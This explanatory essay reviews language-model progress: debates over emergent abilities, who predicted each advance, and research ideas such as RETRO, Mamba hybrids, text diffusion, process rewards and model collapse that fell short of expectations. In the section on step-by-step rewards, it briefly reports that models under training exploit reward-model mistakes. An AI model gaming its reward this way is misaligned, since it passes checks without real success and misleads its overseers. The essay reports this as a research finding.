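Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), they listed dozens of tasks on which models scored near chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. One was the word-sense test that GPT-3 had failed. PaLM beat chance on it, even though it had the same left-to-right design that Brown and colleagues suspected had caused GPT-3's failure. Wei and colleagues concluded that researchers could not predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models.

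Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharp rise often comes from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of an exact answer is p¹⁰. Imagine six models, each trained with ten times as much compute as the last:

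| Model | Accuracy per token | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 99% | 90.4% |

Accuracy per token rises steadily, while exact answers seem to appear suddenly between the fourth model and the sixth. A small test makes the change look even sharper, because with 100 questions the first model has about a 90% chance of scoring zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved much more smoothly when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. More than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence they examined in BIG-bench appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

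This argument doesn't explain every jump. For example, GPT-3's accuracy at two-digit addition jumped between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. The answers have at most three digits, and even if the model had to get three separate digits right, its accuracy per digit would have risen from about 49% to 82%. The previous increase in model size would have added only about 5 points. There was only one model of each size, so chance may have played a part. Du and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that performance on some tasks stayed no better than random guessing until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring.

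Partial credit also matters little to someone who needs a working program or a valid proof. After a sudden improvement, researchers can sometimes find steady progress that led up to it, but it is unclear how often they could find that progress beforehand, without knowing which task to examine or how much accuracy the task requires.

### Who expected each step

The evidence for the steps before 2021 comes mostly from remarks in papers. The table also includes Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), which *AI 2027 vs. Reality* credits with foreseeing the boom in chatbots and chain-of-thought reasoning. Kokotajlo later led the work on *AI 2027*.

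| Step | Who expected it | Who expected something else | Main surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Its developers thought large models might learn tasks from ordinary text | The same developers had not expected it to translate French | Ability |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Kaplan and McCandlish predicted continued gains from size | Bisk and colleagues thought ever larger models were the wrong path | Ability |
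| Chinchilla, 2022 | Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017 that data should grow faster than models | Laboratories following the 2020 scaling laws put more compute into size | Method |
| Minerva, 2022 | None of the forecasters in Steinhardt's account | Steinhardt and the contest's forecasters expected such scores years later | Date |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Kokotajlo foresaw popular chatbots | OpenAI staff guessed at most 100,000 users in the first week | Public effect |
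| GPT-4, 2023 | OpenAI predicted its loss, and Steinhardt's range included its MMLU score | The contest's forecasters expected a much lower MMLU score | Date |
| o1 and o3, 2024 | Brown and colleagues had suggested reinforcement learning in 2020 | Cotra expected slower progress on FrontierMath | Method and date |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | Sutskever had said that gains from larger pretraining runs were levelling off | Many people expected another leap like GPT-4 | Ability, which they overestimated |
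| Agents, 2025 | *AI 2027* described useful but unreliable agents | Forecasters expected higher SWE-bench scores and much lower revenue | Date and public effect |
| Advanced mathematics, 2026 | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2025 that a Millennium problem was close to solution | Most LEAP experts thought success by 2030 unlikely | Date |
| Faster pretraining gains, 2026 | OpenAI kept investing in pretraining research | Sutskever had predicted the end of pretraining in its existing form | Method |

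When enough people make predictions, someone will usually be right, so the second column makes these advances look more predictable than they were. A forecaster's complete record is a fairer test. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

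## Advances that were expected to matter and did not

Most research ideas never reach a frontier model, and usually nobody expected them to. A fair list of disappointments should therefore include only ideas that informed people expected to change the strongest models, and each idea should be judged against what those people predicted. Such ideas could stay marginal, survive in another form, arrive late or lose out to something simpler. For example, the trillion-parameter sparse models of 2021 disappointed, but their design later became common. The reasoning gains that people hoped to get from images remained small.

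| Expected advance | Who expected it | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval during pretraining | Researchers at DeepMind and Nvidia | Lost out to ordinary search, though a related kind of memory has appeared |
| State-space models in place of attention | Mamba's inventors | Survives in hybrids that keep some attention |
| Text diffusion | Google and the start-up Inception | Marginal, as far as outsiders can tell |
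| Small models trained on textbook-like data | Microsoft researchers | Survives as an ingredient in training larger models |
| Step-by-step reward models and tree search | OpenAI researchers and Demis Hassabis | Lost out to rewards for final answers |
| Agent programs and plugins | Andrej Karpathy and OpenAI | Arrived about two years late, in another form |
| Model collapse, an expected obstacle | Ilia Shumailov and colleagues | No sign of it in frontier models |

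Closed laboratories rarely disclose their architectures, so these outcomes are partly inferred. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* covered 102 models by September 2026, but no Claude or Gemini model and no recent closed GPT model. Any of the missing models could use an advance on this list.

### Retrieval during pretraining

A model that stores facts in its parameters needs many parameters, and its developer has to train it again to update them. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind tried to separate knowledge from computation. Their model, RETRO, consults a database throughout training and use:

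1. The software splits the database into chunks of 64 tokens, and a fixed BERT model turns each chunk into a vector.
2. After every 64 tokens of RETRO's own text, the software finds the stored chunks with the most similar vectors.
3. A small encoder processes these chunks and the text that followed them in their original documents.
4. Extra attention layers let the main network use the result when it predicts the next 64 tokens.

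RETRO, a 7.5-billion-parameter model that retrieved passages from a database, predicted a varied collection of text about as well as GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, which were roughly 25 times larger. Some of the gain came from copying test passages that were also in the database, which partly explains why perplexity fell to 3.92 on one set of Wikipedia articles. On factual questions, RETRO scored 45.5%, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without retrieval and 54.7% for the best rival system.

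Researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere still saw retrieval as a basis for "future foundation models". Wang, Ping and colleagues found in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) that RETRO beat an equivalent GPT model on knowledge-heavy tasks and matched it on others. Several of them then scaled the method to 48 billion parameters in *InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023), where retrieval made the model as good at predicting text as an ordinary one four times larger. But after instruction tuning, the model got comparable results without its retrieval encoder.

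Developers found it simpler to put retrieved documents in the prompt. This works with any model, and a model trained to use tools can decide when to search, whereas RETRO retrieves after every chunk. This approach also doesn't seem to need an enormous database. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), Singh, Yu and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and gave them retrieved passages when they answered. A database with one token per parameter typically provided 91% of the largest gain from retrieval. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) notes that few methods build memory into pretraining.

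One of these few, Engram, has reached a major open-weight model. Cheng, Tian and colleagues described it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). Engram uses the last few tokens to look up learned vectors in a huge table, and the network weights them according to the context. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram beat a plain mixture of experts of equal size and compute by 3.4 points on MMLU and by 5.0 on a set of reasoning tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's September model has 196 billion Engram parameters and 552 billion others. Engram stores learned patterns rather than documents, so it can't be updated as easily as RETRO.

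### State-space models and hybrids

Attention has a similar storage problem, because it keeps keys and values for every earlier token. A state-space model keeps a summary of fixed size instead, so its cost per token stays the same however long the text is. In simplified form, it updates the summary h with each token x and produces an output y:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Earlier versions used the same A, B and C for every token. If A were always 0.9, only 0.003% of a token's contribution would remain after 100 more tokens. *Mamba* (2023) introduced a design in which these values depend on the current token, so the network can keep an important word and ignore filler. Unlike an LSTM, the network can also process a whole training passage in parallel. The paper reported that a 3-billion-parameter Mamba model matched transformers twice its size, and presented the design as a possible backbone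 for general models.

The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush had already bet on whether attention would last. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. In a 2024 question on the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters put the chance of a similar outcome at 98%.

Frankle will probably win, but many open models now use full attention in only a minority of their layers. A fixed-size summary has to discard something, and that may be a detail a later question needs. Raschka explains in *hybrid attention* that a few full-attention layers restore access to individual tokens, while recurrent layers process most of the sequence with less compute. Qwen's hybrids have three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer. Kimi K3 has nearly the same ratio, with full attention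 in 24 of its 93 layers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. Its other layers use linear attention, a relative of Mamba that also keeps a fixed-size state.

In 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax went back to ordinary attention for its M2 model. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* reports that linear attention had seemed fine on regular prompts but was inaccurate in reasoning and long conversations. By March 2026, however, Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* said hybrid models seemed to be spreading everywhere at once.

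Models without any attention are still mostly small. *Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, 2026) converted a billion-parameter transformer into a Mamba-like model, and perplexity rose only from 13.86 to 14.01, although gaps remained on some tasks. Attention also now needs much less memory and computation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shares stored keys and values across layers and looks up only selected ones. Its main store takes 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens, so replacing attention entirely would now save much less than it would have in 2023.

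### Text diffusion

Diffusion models aim to speed up generating text rather than reading it. A common type starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time over repeated passes, much as BERT restored hidden words. Google demonstrated an experimental version, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. It wrote about 1,500 tokens a second and nearly matched the company's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on HumanEval (89.6% against 90.2%), but it was far behind on GPQA (40.4% against 56.5%).

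Speed and accuracy conflict because words depend on one another. Suppose two blanks should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. If the model fills both at once and chooses each word independently, half of its answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". It can avoid this by filling fewer blanks per pass, but that is slower.

Research on diffusion language models continued in 2026. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained several diffusion designs with 1.7 billion parameters. One predicted text less well than an ordinary language model but beat it on GSM8K's word problems, which suggests that perplexity, the usual measure of text prediction, is a poor way to compare the two kinds. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a growing trend of converting ordinary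 models into diffusion models, which avoids most of the computation needed for pretraining.

None of this has visibly changed the frontier. Developers can also speed up an ordinary model by having a small module draft several tokens, which the main model then checks all at once. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does this, and its developers could add the drafting module after pretraining the model in the usual way.

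### Small models trained on textbook-like data

Microsoft researchers hoped to save compute by changing the training text instead of the network. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained it on 6 billion tokens of carefully selected web data and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Training took four days on eight A100 processors. Phi-1 scored 50.6% on HumanEval, slightly above OpenAI's figure for GPT-3.5. The researchers thought better data might change the scaling laws and let much smaller models match large ones.

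The synthetic textbooks clearly helped, but the result was narrow. Phi-1 scored only 29% on HumanEval before its final training on short programming exercises, which resemble the benchmark's problems. The more general phi-1.5 did about as well as models five times its size on many benchmarks. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), a version of phi-1.5 trained only on filtered web data scored 17.2% on HumanEval, against 34.1% for one trained mainly on synthetic text.

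But a small model can't store many facts. Phi-4, from December 2024, had 14 billion parameters and beat GPT-4o on GPQA, yet it answered only 3% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. Someone also has to train a stronger model to write the textbooks. And developers of large models can use the same kind of text, so it doesn't give small models a lasting advantage.

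Large developers adopted synthetic data and kept training at large scale. DeepSeek credits better data for part of V4.1-Flash's efficiency, but it pretrained the model on 45 trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times the size of phi-1's collection. Researchers are also still improving synthetic textbooks. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) tests ways of organising them for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, though with only one training run per condition.

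### Step-by-step reward models and tree search

In 2023 many researchers thought that models would learn to reason by having each step graded. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the whole. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two by using each to choose the best of many solutions to problems from the MATH test. The process model did better at every amount of training data. In the largest comparison, it was trained on about 800,000 steps labelled by people and chose a correct solution 78% of the time, against 72% for the outcome model.

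Demis Hassabis also expected search to matter. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4*, he told Wired that Gemini would combine language models with reinforcement learning, tree search and other techniques from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. Tree search explores several continuations from each point and spends more effort on those rated highly by a value model, which is trained to predict success.

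DeepSeek tried both methods before it settled on R1's simpler training, and it described the failures in the first version of its R1 paper. It gave three reasons for dropping process rewards:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is right. Automatic labels were not good enough, and people could not label enough steps by hand.
- A model under training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model takes extra work and compute.

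*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an automatic method for scoring each step of a solution. A model finishes the solution several times from that step, and the score is how often the result is correct. At 8 attempts per step, a 20-step solution needs 160 completions. A bad step can still score well if the model recovers from it later.

Tree search failed for a different reason. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000. DeepSeek capped the number of continuations at each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. It also depended on an accurate value model, which was difficult to train. DeepSeek found that both methods could help choose among finished or partial answers, but did not find them worth the resources they required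 in large-scale training.

Reinforcement learning on final answers made much of this unnecessary. Models learned to check their work and return to earlier steps within one chain of thought, without a separate program to manage the search. Hassabis was right about reinforcement learning, but publicly described reasoning models mostly do not use tree search. Tree search worked better where software could check each step. DeepMind's AlphaProof searched for proofs in a formal language and helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

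Process rewards are also returning in that form. *VeriGate* (2026) still warns that models exploit learned step rewards, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces them with checks by a program. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), software extracts specific claims from the model's reasoning and checks them against rules or a solver's output, and the reward is a weighted average of the results. Like RLVR, this works only in fields where such checks exist.

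### AutoGPT and ChatGPT plugins

In March 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a program that prompted GPT-4 to break a goal into tasks, choose an action, read the result and continue. More than 100,000 people bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub within about a month. Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, called such programs the next frontier of prompt engineering.

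Running GPT-4 in a loop as an agent was a sound design, but the model was not reliable enough. Even at 95% success per step, an agent that can't recover from errors completes only about 8% of 50-step tasks. GPT-4 often repeated itself or pursued irrelevant subtasks, and the standard version had a context window of only about 8,000 tokens. Developers fixed these problems mainly by training models on long tasks and giving them larger context windows, rather than by writing more elaborate loops. Claude Code, released in 2025, runs a similar loop with a model that Anthropic had trained for such work.

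OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins the same month, and many observers compared them to an app store. A company described its service in a standard format, and ChatGPT could then send requests to that service, for example to search for flights. Users had to choose which plugins to switch on, and few found them worth the trouble. According to notes by the entrepreneur Raza Habib, Sam Altman said within months that plugins other than web browsing had not found a market, and that companies wanted ChatGPT inside their own apps. OpenAI closed the plugin system in spring 2024.

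The underlying idea of connecting models to tools did much better. Developers trained models to call tools directly, and in November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. By 2026 tool use was a routine part of training. DeepSeek considers V4.1-Flash fully capable of everyday programming and office work, though still behind much larger models on expert scientific tasks.

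### Model collapse

The growing use of synthetic data was expected to cause trouble. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gave a well-known warning in 2023, and again in *Nature* in 2024, that models trained on the output of earlier models would gradually lose information about the original data. If so, synthetic text could not relieve the predicted data shortage, and AI-written web pages would contaminate the remaining supply of human text.

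When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. If one passage in 10,000 concerns an unusual subject, a model that has learned this frequency exactly still has a 37% chance of never mentioning the subject in the 10,000 passages it writes to train its successor. If that happens, the successor can't learn about the subject or pass it on.

Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on model output with the smallest OPT model, which has 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, fine-tuned a new copy on that, and repeated the process. After several rounds, the model responded to a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) calls this setup fully synthetic training, because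 after the first round each model trains only on its predecessor's output. When Shumailov's group kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance declined only slightly.

Developers don't normally throw away their human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares replacing the data in each round of training with adding to it. In a simple case of linear regression, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data are replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error if they accumulate. Even with full replacement, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that forgetting is slow for simple distributions when each round has many samples. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites analyses that tie severe collapse to strong assumptions.

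Developers also select what they train on. When DeepSeek kept only R1's correct solutions, the checking program added information that the model's raw output lacked. Such checking protects mathematics and code better than writing or history, where no program can detect a missing subject or a narrowing style. Models could therefore still slowly lose variety in those areas, and average benchmark scores would probably not show it.
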